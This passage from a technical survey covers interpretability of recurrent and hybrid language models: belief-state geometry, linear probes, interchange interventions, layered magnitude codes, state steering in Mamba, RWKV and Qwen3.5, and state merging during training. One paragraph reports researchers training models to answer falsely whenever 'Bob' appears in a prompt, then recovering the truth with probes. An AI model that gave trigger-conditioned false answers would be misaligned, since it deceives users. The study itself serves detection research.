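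Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three conditions and three symbols. The source tends to stay in its present condition, and each condition produces one symbol more often than the others. Every symbol therefore moves the belief towards one corner of the triangle of possible beliefs. Each update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeated updates produce copies inside copies. The result is a fractal with uncountably many points, a shape unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

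They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3 and recorded its activations for every possible input. The activations were vectors of 64 numbers. For each input they also calculated the correct belief $b$, and then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ for which

$$b \approx W a + c$$

fits best, where $a$ is the vector of activations. Plotting $Wa + c$ for all inputs gave a recognizable copy of the fractal.

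Regression from 64 numbers to three can find patterns that mean little, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each input was paired with another input's belief, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

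### When two histories share a next-step prediction

Training only rewards the network for predicting the next symbol, but to predict well, the network must still distinguish some histories that give the same next-symbol probabilities. A source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit shows why.

Suppose an observer starts with no idea where in the pattern the source is. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or that the 0 began the pattern and a 1 follows. The next symbol therefore has a one-half probability of being 1 after either history. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but has only a one-quarter probability of being 0 in the second. A recurrent network that merged the two histories into one state would predict the next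 symbol just as well, but would predict the one after it less accurately.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction. The researchers measured the distance between the transformer's activations for each pair of belief states. Distances between the beliefs themselves explained 95 percent of the variation in the activation distances ($R^2$ of 0.95), while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31 percent. This time the regression needed the activations of all layers together. A transformer's last layer only has to supply the next prediction, so it can drop the other distinctions, but a recurrent network has to keep them in the state it carries forward.

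Training produced a belief that a linear map could read, but the theory does not require this. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly but does not represent the belief-state geometry linearly.

### Recurrent networks and sources of quantum form

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to recurrent networks. They trained an LSTM, a GRU, a plain tanh network and a transformer on each of four sources. Every network had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight symbols. The regression used the activations of all four layers and gave more weight to more likely sequences.

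Two of the sources have a compact description in terms of quantum memory and none in terms of finitely many hidden conditions. One of these, the Bloch Walk, has four symbols. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many conditions. The belief is a point in a disk instead of a triangle, with coordinates $u$ and $v$ that both start at 0. With the researchers' settings, the probability of the symbol 0 is $p = 0.25 + 0.069v$, and after a 0 the coordinates become

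$$v' = \frac{0.069 + 0.25v}{p}, \qquad u' = \frac{-0.24u}{p}$$

The other three symbols have similar rules, which use ordinary arithmetic on two numbers and need no quantum hardware. "Quantum" refers to the shape of the set of beliefs, which is a disk. A disk has no corners, so the beliefs cannot all be mixtures of a finite list of hidden conditions.

Another source, the Moon process, doesn't even have a finite quantum description, but an update of the same general kind with three numbers generates it exactly.

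After training, all four kinds of network gave good fits on all four sources, while untrained networks gave poor ones. On the Bloch Walk, the fit error for the LSTM and the transformer fell more than 80 percent below that of an untrained network within the first 20 to 40 rounds of training. Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding fitted points. As an alternative, they tried the beliefs of a model that remembers only the last three symbols.

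| Source | Compact description | R² for angles, exact beliefs | R² for angles, three-symbol memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three hidden conditions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three numbers, no finite quantum form | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

(The figures are for the LSTM and the transformer.)

For the Bloch Walk, the three-symbol model has 64 states, which would just fit into a layer of 64 units, but the networks learned something else. This counts against the simplest form of the automaton view, in which training sorts histories into a modest number of separate clusters.

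However, the rival was weak, because many of its belief states are either identical or at right angles to each other, so any network whose activations vary smoothly would fit it badly. A model that weights recent symbols smoothly would be a stronger rival. The inputs were also at most eight symbols long, so the networks saw only a finite number of histories from each source. A finite classical model could therefore describe the data the networks saw, even though none could describe the sources themselves.

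### Whether the network uses the belief

A good linear fit can't settle this, so the natural check is to intervene on the hidden state. For the two-state source, the belief after 1, 0, 0, 0 is (1/4, 3/4) and the chance of a 1 is 3/8. Under the belief view, if a researcher changes the hidden state so that the regression gives (1/2, 1/2), the network's predicted chance of a 1 should drop to 1/4. If a 0 follows, that chance should then be 1/3 instead of 2/5.

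The researcher has to change only the part of the hidden state that the regression reads and leave the rest alone. Swapping in the whole state from another run would prove nothing, because the whole state determines everything a recurrent network does afterwards, so the swap would work whatever the state means. The evidence from Riechers and colleagues consists of regressions, so it leaves this question open for LSTMs and GRUs.

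Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, ran this kind of test on transformers. They gave pretrained language models long sequences from hidden Markov models as prompts. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they could read the ideal observer's belief from nearly every layer using a regression. They then made the smallest change to the activations that would make the regression output a different belief. In the later layers, this shifted the model's prediction accordingly. The belief was already readable in the first three layers, but for a source that changed slowly and emitted noisy symbols, even replacing the entire activation vector there had no effect. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but the interventions failed completely.

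They also compared several candidate algorithms. A weighted combination of the last four symbols, with weights learned from the prompt, had the internal quantities that most strongly affected Qwen's predictions. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the belief from a finite window of recent symbols instead of carrying out the exact updates, even where a longer memory would help. A tiny transformer they trained on a single source did almost exactly the same, with a window of about eight symbols.

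This is a good objection to the belief view of transformers, but it doesn't apply directly to recurrent networks. A transformer can look up the last four symbols, whereas a recurrent network has to carry them in its state, where a belief usually takes much less room. The two accounts are also hard to tell apart on many sources. For the two-state source, the last ten symbols determine the belief exactly at 99.4 percent of steps, because a run of ten or more zeros is rare. A fair test needs a source whose distant past often affects the belief.

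A transformer can also compute beliefs differently from Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention mechanism starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on older ones. These sums form a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule produces, and the rest of the layer then transforms it into approximately the right shape. A recurrent network can apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, so it has less need of this intermediate step.

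Whether the belief view applies also depends on the network's task. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to generate sequences with the statistics of a hidden Markov model, using random noise as input. Without noise, the networks settled at a single fixed point rather than at a separate attractor for each hidden condition. With noise, the state circled around a loop, lingering in slow regions that corresponded to different outputs. Networks trained on chain-shaped sources with more hidden conditions did not develop correspondingly more slow regions. Interventions confirmed that a small group of units triggered the jumps between regions. These results don't contradict the belief view, because it applies to networks trained to predict, and a network that generates a sequence has nothing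 to infer from it. They do mean that a hidden Markov model in the training data doesn't guarantee a belief state in the network.

### Larger models and ordinary text

The tests so far depend on knowing the hidden conditions behind the data, and nobody can write those down for English. The number of values needed to describe a belief also grows as fast as a state table does. A belief over all the combinations of ten yes-or-no facts about a text needs 1,023 numbers.

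A network can avoid this if it tracks each fact separately, which takes only ten numbers in the example. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five small sources, using a single symbol for each combination of their outputs. A belief over all the combinations needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 10. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation fell to about 10, and each source had its own subspace at right angles to the others. Separate beliefs lose no information when the sources stay independent given the symbols. When the researchers added hidden dependencies between the sources, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. This makes the view more plausible for large networks, although the data were again synthetic.

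In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model, prompts of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a bent line. When the researchers pushed the activations straight from the 300 end towards the 700 end, the predictions at the halfway point were centred on 500 but far too spread out. Following the bend kept the standard deviation close to the correct value of 100. They conclude that straight-line steering takes the activations outside the set that represents the model's beliefs. The halfway point might instead represent uncertainty between the two means, since an observer who thought 300 and 700 equally likely would also predict a wide spread, with a standard deviation of about 224.

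Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text that was closer to ordinary language but still had a known source. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program shifted its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Because the program controlled the shifts, Jerpelea could calculate the belief of an observer who knew everything about the process.

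A small transformer trained from scratch on these texts imperfectly tracked the hidden direction. The regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 and picked the right direction for 58 percent of tokens, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. But a control model, trained on texts in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 and 52 percent on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing what each direction does to the text, and only a small part from having learned how the directions follow one another, although a full belief state requires both.

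In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) had no known source to work from and searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B on web text for triangles and similar shapes. Several unrelated features can happen to fill a triangle, so Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The most promising candidate seemed to track grammatical person, with corners for "I", "you" and third-person text. Steering the model towards a chosen corner worked best for this candidate, with a score of 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. The candidate's predictive advantage also vanished in the middle of the triangle, where a belief divided between several conditions should matter most.

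## The view that concepts are directions in the state

Researchers can test the belief view only on a source whose hidden conditions they know, but they can look for directions without that knowledge. They pick a variable that the task seems to need, such as a count, and search for a direction in the hidden state along which that variable changes.

If a network keeps each variable along its own direction, a probe can read each variable separately, and an intervention can change one without changing the others. We could then describe the network with a list of named variables and rules, even where we couldn't write a full state table. The line attractor in the sentiment networks is a simple example, with one direction for the running score.

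### Single cells with a readable meaning

The simplest direction is a single unit, and the early discoveries were of this kind. In 2015 Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. Most memory cells had no obvious meaning, but one was active only inside quotation marks. Another tracked the position in the line, which helps predict the line break.

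Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a variant of the LSTM on Amazon reviews and found one unit, out of 4,096, that separated positive reviews from negative ones. Holding that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the text the network generated. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues found two units in an LSTM language model that stored the subject's number across long sentences, one for singular and one for plural. Removing them made the network choose the wrong verb form more often when another noun stood between the subject and the verb.

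There is generally no reason to expect a variable to correspond to a single unit. The rewriting that Michaud and colleagues used to simplify networks can mix the units in any way without changing the outputs. The gates in a GRU or an LSTM act on each unit separately, which makes it somewhat more likely that a variable will correspond to a single unit but doesn't guarantee it. Later researchers therefore look for directions that combine many units.

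### What a probe can and cannot show

A linear probe estimates a variable from the state as a weighted sum of the units' activations. The researcher fits the weights on some sequences and tests them on others. The linear fits to belief states were linear probes.

A good probe score shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a state holds the same count in each of two units, and the rest of the network reads only one of them. A probe on the other unit would recover the count perfectly, yet changing that unit would have no effect on the output.

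Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to read between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols followed by a trigger symbol, then produce as many response symbols as there were demonstration symbols and stop. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly rose and fell with the count. When the researchers copied the values of both units from one run into another, the network's behavior matched the new count in only 39.9 percent of cases. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

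### Interchange interventions along learned directions

An interchange intervention copies part of the state from one run into another. To change only the count, the researcher has to know which part of the state holds it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny feedforward example of how this can go wrong. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

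$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$$

The natural description has one variable for each input. The units are (−0.34, 0.94) on the inputs 0, 1 and (0.60, 1.28) on the inputs 1, 1. If we copy $h_1$ from the second run into the first, then under this description both variables should be 1 and the network should output "true". But the units become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

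The description is right despite the wrong choice of units. The weights rotate the plane of inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating it back gives coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the researcher swaps the first of these coordinates and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the units become (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

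1. Choose a symbolic description, one variable in it, and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Take pairs of runs, and use the description to work out what the output should be if the variable's value moved from the source run to the base run.
3. Rotate both states with a matrix $R$, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network continue.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
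5. Score the result on new pairs.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. On the task with two pairs of shapes, Geiger and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on a trained feedforward network. The best swap of whole units that they found reached 73 percent.

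The best evidence from ordinary recurrent networks again comes from the counting task. Grant and colleagues compared two programs. One has a single count that goes up with each demonstration symbol and down with each response symbol, plus a variable for the current phase. The other keeps two counts that only go up, and stops when they are equal. In GRUs and LSTMs trained with different symbols for the two phases but no symbols for numbers, swaps based on the single count and the phase worked much better than swaps based on the two counts. A plot of one GRU's states also fits the single-count program. The state moved in steps along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger, and came back along a parallel line.

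This result did not hold when the demonstration and the response used the same symbol. Rotations then scored poorly on GRUs for both programs. Allowing any invertible linear map, so that the directions for different variables no longer had to be at right angles, raised accuracy above 95 percent for both programs. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a map that can mix variables can turn one program into the other. This is a mild version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unlimited maps. The linear map still did not fit every program, as a further one reached only 72.2 percent on the GRUs trained with different symbols and 89.4 percent on the others.

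A variable found with a rotation can be misnamed even when the rotation scores perfectly. Geiger and colleagues found a part of a transformer's state that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then found that they could split that part almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words there and compared them later. They could not split the equality variables in the shapes task this way, so those variables seem to be real.

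### Fillers and roles

To store a sequence, a network needs variables such as "the second item", each of which can take many values. Giving every combination of item and position its own direction is wasteful. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that a more economical scheme closely approximates what recurrent networks do with digit sequences. Each item (the filler) has one vector $f$, each position (the role) has one vector $r$, and the state is a linear function of the sum

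$$\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $f_i$ with an entry of $r_i$. Multiplying the sum by a vector $u_j$ recovers the item in position $j$ if the dot product of $u_j$ with $r_j$ is 1 and its dot product with every other role vector is 0. Such vectors exist for all positions only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

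*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) extends this account to language models and argues that it explains why several methods work. On this account, a linear probe recovers a filler from its role, and a swap between prompts replaces one filler with another. Zhang and McCoy fitted the scheme to the final states of plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced the real states with the fitted ones, the networks still produced the right output 99.97 percent of the time. For three transformer language models reading sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the fit explained at least 60 percent of the variation in the activations. Swaps built from the fitted fillers and roles had almost exactly the same effects as real swaps between prompts.

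Linear probes did noticeably worse for some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs, although the fitted state contained enough information for a nearly perfect copy. So a state can be a sum of fillers and roles without having a separate direction for every position.

### A memory in layers

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found networks in which this happens throughout (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained GRUs on a million random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The network had to repeat each sequence after a start signal, receiving each of its own outputs as the next input. The researchers intervened on the state at the end of the input, which holds all the information the network has about the sequence.

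They first looked for a separate set of directions for each position by training a rotation, as in distributed alignment search, and learning which rotated coordinates belonged to which position. Then they tried a set of directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they assumed that a position corresponds to a magnitude. The entries below are the share of sequences that came out exactly right.

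| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Directions for single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Directions for pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-token test was the hardest because it replaced about half of the positions at once. But the pair test also failed completely on the two smallest networks, even though it changed one token at a time, as the magnitude test did.

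The researchers call the code in these small networks an onion. In a simplified version, the state has one entry for each of three symbols, a, b and c. The first token adds 1 to its symbol's entry, the second adds 0.4, and the third adds 0.16. The sequence b, a, b then gives 0.4 for a, 1.16 for b and 0 for c.

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest entry, which is b. It receives b as its next input and subtracts 1 from that entry, which leaves 0.4, 0.16 and 0. The entry for a is now the largest, so the network outputs a and subtracts 0.4. Only the 0.16 for b is left, so it outputs b again. This works because the amounts stored for all the later tokens always add up to less than the amount for the current one. The bit-shifting device described earlier similarly stored its inputs at different scales.

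No direction in this state shows whether the second token is a. If it is, the entry for a can be 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, depending on the other two tokens. If it isn't, the entry can be 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. The values from the two sets alternate in pairs, so no threshold separates them. Adding the entries for b and c doesn't help, because in sequences made only of a and b, the entry for b is always 1.56 minus the entry for a. Swapping the entry for a between two runs would change all three positions together.

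In the real 64-unit network, all the update gates closed gradually and together as the network processed the input, so each token changed the state less than the one before. In the 1,024-unit network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which froze a separate group of units for each token.

For the magnitude test, the researchers learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position. They replaced one token at position $j$ with

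$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The constants $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are vectors, so each unit can have its own decay rate. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 instead of learning them, accuracy dropped to 21 percent.

Probes on the 64-unit networks support this. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 percent of the time, a small feedforward network 4 percent, and a probe that peeled off one token after another 97 percent. The researchers also trained 64-unit networks that couldn't peel because they did not receive their own outputs while repeating. In those networks, the linear probe reached 89 percent and the pair directions 95 percent. The search can therefore find directions in networks of this size when they exist.

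### How much the larger networks settle

The layered code could be a quirk of very small networks. The results partly support this, since networks with 512 and 1,024 units had a clean set of directions for every position. Networks seem to use directions when they have enough dimensions, and 64 is few for keeping apart the 270 combinations of nine positions and 30 symbols.

However, how much room is enough depends on the task. The network with 128 units made almost no mistakes, yet single-token directions scored 0.01 and pair directions only 0.54. Csordás and colleagues group it with the linear networks in their introduction, but it fits the magnitude description better, scoring 0.89 on that test. Large language models have to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so they may also be pushed toward a magnitude code, although the experiment did not test any. There is also reason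 to expect them to use such a code less, because it gives access to items only in a fixed order and a language model often needs something from the middle of a text.

The magnitude intervention also worked on the largest networks, where directions exist. The researchers suggest that gates closing one after another resemble a gradual fading closely enough for the intervention to imitate them. A successful intervention is therefore compatible with more than one account of how the network encodes information.

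Another reply is that a layered memory also fits the filler-role account, as a sum of fillers multiplied by their roles, which are the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. But these roles lie on one line, so they are not linearly independent and no vector $u_j$ can pick out a single position. Zhang and McCoy tested networks with 256 units on only 120 combinations of symbol and position, which are much easier to fit than 270 combinations in 64 units.

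The small GRUs can still be described with named variables, one for each position, and this description predicts the effects of most interventions. The layered code rules out only the assumption that each variable has its own direction. A researcher who used only linear tools would have found nothing, even though the network follows a simple rule.

### Moving the tools to recurrent language models

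Modern recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV have many layers, and information moves through them along two routes. The residual stream is a vector that passes from layer to layer at one position in the text. The recurrent state belongs to a single layer and passes from one token to the next. Only the recurrent state is a hidden state in the sense used so far, but most tools developed for transformers read the residual stream.

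In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools. The first was steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour. They computed the direction as the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and activations on answers that don't. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. Some behaviours, such as flattery, hardly changed in either model.

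The tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, worked much as it does in transformers, with better predictions in later layers. The researchers also trained models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts with "Alice" instead of "Bob" could still recover the correct answer from the activations on "Bob" prompts.

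The lens and these probes read the residual stream, not the recurrent state. In one experiment, which they call state steering, Paulo and colleagues changed the recurrent state by adding a direction to it once, just before the model's reply. A direction computed from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" made an RWKV model tell a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of steering each alone, probably because a change in the residual stream already alters the state.

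### A matrix that the model updates linearly

In many current models the recurrent state of a layer is a set of matrices. Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models, has three recurrent layers for every layer of ordinary attention. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update for one of its matrices as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^{\top}$$

*A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) explains that the matrix works as a store of keys and values. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a gate $\alpha_t$ that lets old content fade, and a gate $\beta_t$ that sets how strongly to write. It reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query vector. If both gates are 1 and the key has length 1, the update erases whatever the matrix held under $k_t$ and stores $v_t$ there. Mamba's simpler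 update lets the old state fade and adds a new term.

Such a model also has memory outside the matrix. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), each recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 keeps a short window of recent inputs, and the attention layers keep a record that grows with the text.

For a given text, the new matrix is a linear function of the old one, so it is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. A researcher can calculate how much of the matrix comes from each token, which is much harder in a GRU. *LaTIM* (2025) uses such a decomposition to analyse Mamba token by token, as researchers do with attention in transformers. Each term $k_t v_t^{\top}$ written to the matrix also has the same form as a filler bound to a role, so that structure is built into the design.

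Linearity also makes the effect of an edit predictable. In a GRU, a change to the state alters the gates at the next step, which alters the state again. In a linear recurrent layer, the gates and keys come from the layers below, so an edit to the matrix leaves them as they were. The edit then passes through known matrices from step to step. If a researcher adds a small term $v w^{\top}$ to the matrix, the change in the model's score for a given word is approximately

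$$\Delta \approx G\,(w \cdot q)\,(v \cdot e)$$

where $G$ is the product of the gates $\alpha$ since the edit, $q$ is the query that reads the matrix, and $e$ is the word's output vector.

Young tested this on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The method learns a dictionary of typical writes, each with the same form as $k_t v_t^{\top}$. Replacing a real write with the best dictionary entry disturbed the final prediction less than deleting the write did in 92.4 percent of cases. For eight dictionary entries, the formula explained about 98 percent of the variation in the measured changes. In another test, Young chose words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next word, and wrote the matching direction into three consecutive states. The chosen word then appeared in every continuation, up from a third without the edit. (Young believes this to be the first steering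 of the state itself in such a layer, but the French story came two years earlier.)

So far the method has mostly failed on other models. In a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the dictionary entries beat deletion only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the formula failed. In RWKV-7 the rate was 45 percent. The same replacement test did work on a small Mamba-2 model, at 88 percent, though the formula failed there too. Two dictionaries trained from different random starts shared fewer than 1 percent of their entries. We can work out from the linear update how a stored item fades and how the layer reads it, but not what the keys and values mean, because nonlinear layers compute them and use the result.

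### Reading, steering and using a concept

Swaps between prompts give stronger evidence about what a recurrent state does in a large model. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value paired with one key. An attention layer looks up the value, and the researchers wanted to know what the recurrent layers contribute.

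Researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same list but different questions, stopping just before the last token. They copied the recurrent states of the three layers below the attention layer from the first prompt to the second. In 99 percent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying the states of the other groups of recurrent layers they tried never had this effect. So these three states hold the key the model will look up.

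Deleting the output of the same three layers left the accuracy at 100 percent, because later layers made up for the loss. A researcher who relied on deletion would have missed these layers. The swap locates the variable in three layers, but it moves whole matrices, so it doesn't show that the key lies along particular directions. In the 27-billion-parameter model, swapping the outputs of any single group of layers didn't redirect the answer, and the researchers had to swap the outputs of several groups together.

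Other work casts doubt on claims to have found the one place where a model does something. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the parts of Mamba-2 that respond strongly to boundaries such as line breaks. Removing the parts that a probe singled out changed the model's behaviour, but removing an almost entirely different set of highly active parts changed it as much or more.

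In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) read concepts directly from the recurrent states of several Mamba models. For each layer, they computed a matrix that describes how a small change in the state affects the model's final activations, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by this matrix gives a vector that the output layer can translate into words. In Mamba-2, the method recovered the unstated intermediate steps of a problem better from the state than from the residual stream in all six types of task.

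One prompt was a question about which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands, and it didn't include the word "Seattle". In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" was the top word from the end of "Needle" until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the end. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, though, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the state, and the model still answered correctly.

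The researchers then pushed the activations from one concept towards another. In Mamba-2, pushing the state and the residual stream together brought the new concept into the model's top five next words in 333 of 335 trials. But when a question required a further step, the models often named the new concept instead of taking that step. For example, after a change from Einstein to Newton, the right answer to a question about the first name is "Isaac", not "Newton". Without edits, Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 two-step questions correctly. Pushing its recurrent state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, while pushing the state and the residual stream together never did.

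## Does training produce discrete states or graded ones?

The automaton view works only if many different histories lead to practically the same vector, because otherwise there is no short table to recover. Some trained networks do form such firm states, and researchers have followed the process step by step. This seems at odds with the latching trade-off. An update that pulls nearby states together also shrinks the gradient, so training should have trouble forming firm states over long spans.

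### How states merge

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe trained a plain ReLU network with 100 units on parity, using ordinary gradient descent without regularization. The training set was every bit string up to length 10, about 2,000 strings. The trained network also gave the right answers on far longer strings, up to 10,000 bits, the longest they tested.

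After each pass through the data, they gave every string its own state and counted two states as one if their vectors were nearly identical. At first there were few states, because small starting weights put all the vectors close together. The vectors then spread out into a complete tree with one state per string, so the network had memorized the training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the error fell for strings of all lengths at once. The average distance between vectors never fell during training, so a general shrinking of the state space can't explain the mergers.

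Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose the network is right about 0110 but still wrong about 1100, which also has an even number of 1s. The output changes smoothly with the vector, so moving the vector for 1100 towards the one for 0110 improves the output for 1100.

Training could instead make the output less sensitive to the difference between the two vectors. Take two strings that need the same output now and after every continuation. Let $D$ be the squared distance between their vectors, and $S$ the average squared slope of the later outputs between them. The outputs agree once either $D$ or $S$ reaches zero. According to van Rossem and Saxe's equations, the two quantities fall together in such a way that

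$$S - \frac{D}{\kappa} = \text{constant}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, and $\tau_y$ and $\tau_h$ measure how slowly the outputs and the vectors change during training. The states merge if $D$ starts below $\kappa S$. With $\kappa = 1$, for example, a pair that starts at $D = 1$ and $S = 3$ ends at $D = 0$ and $S = 2$, so the states merge. A pair that starts at $D = 3$ and $S = 1$ ends at $D = 2$ and $S = 0$, so the states stay apart. If the two strings need different outputs after some continuation, their states never merge.

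The starting distance depends on the starting weights. If each update initially shrinks distances by an average factor $G$ below 1, the condition becomes roughly

$$C < N\, G^{\,n-m}$$

where $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. More data and smaller weights therefore favour merging, and long strings merge more easily than short ones. With $G = 0.5$ and the same $N$, going from $m = 2$ to $m = 6$ makes the right-hand side 16 times larger.

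The experiments fit these predictions. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. Every network learned its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance (50 percent) to 100 percent at a sharp boundary. Many short strings kept separate states, so the final automaton had far more than two. Standard minimization reduced it to the two-state table. Some pairs of longer strings also failed to merge, possibly because their vectors never came close during training.

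All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In parity, two strings whose future outputs differ also have different current outputs, so a network with no training error can't give them the same vector. The sharp boundary is better evidence for the theory, because a network could fit the training data perfectly without merging any strings.

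The theory also explains the tree. The network applies the same weights ten times to a string of length 10, so one training step tends to move that string's vector further than a short string's. Two vectors that drift in the same direction at different speeds first move apart, even if they later merge. This initial separation was more common in pairs of strings that differed more in length.

Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and on random automata with up to seven states. Their theory models two nearby vectors at a time and leaves out noise, regularization and effects across the whole state space. They also warn that an automaton may not fully describe a network if the data are more complex or continuous.

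### Whether the states correct errors

Two vectors can match in a run without noise even if the network can't recover from a disturbance. Chung and colleagues tested this on three tasks: parity, a running total modulo 6, and the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. They trained the networks on gradually longer sequences, up to length 60. The table gives the longest tested length at which the best one-layer network of each type kept at least 90 percent accuracy.

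| Network | Parity | Total modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
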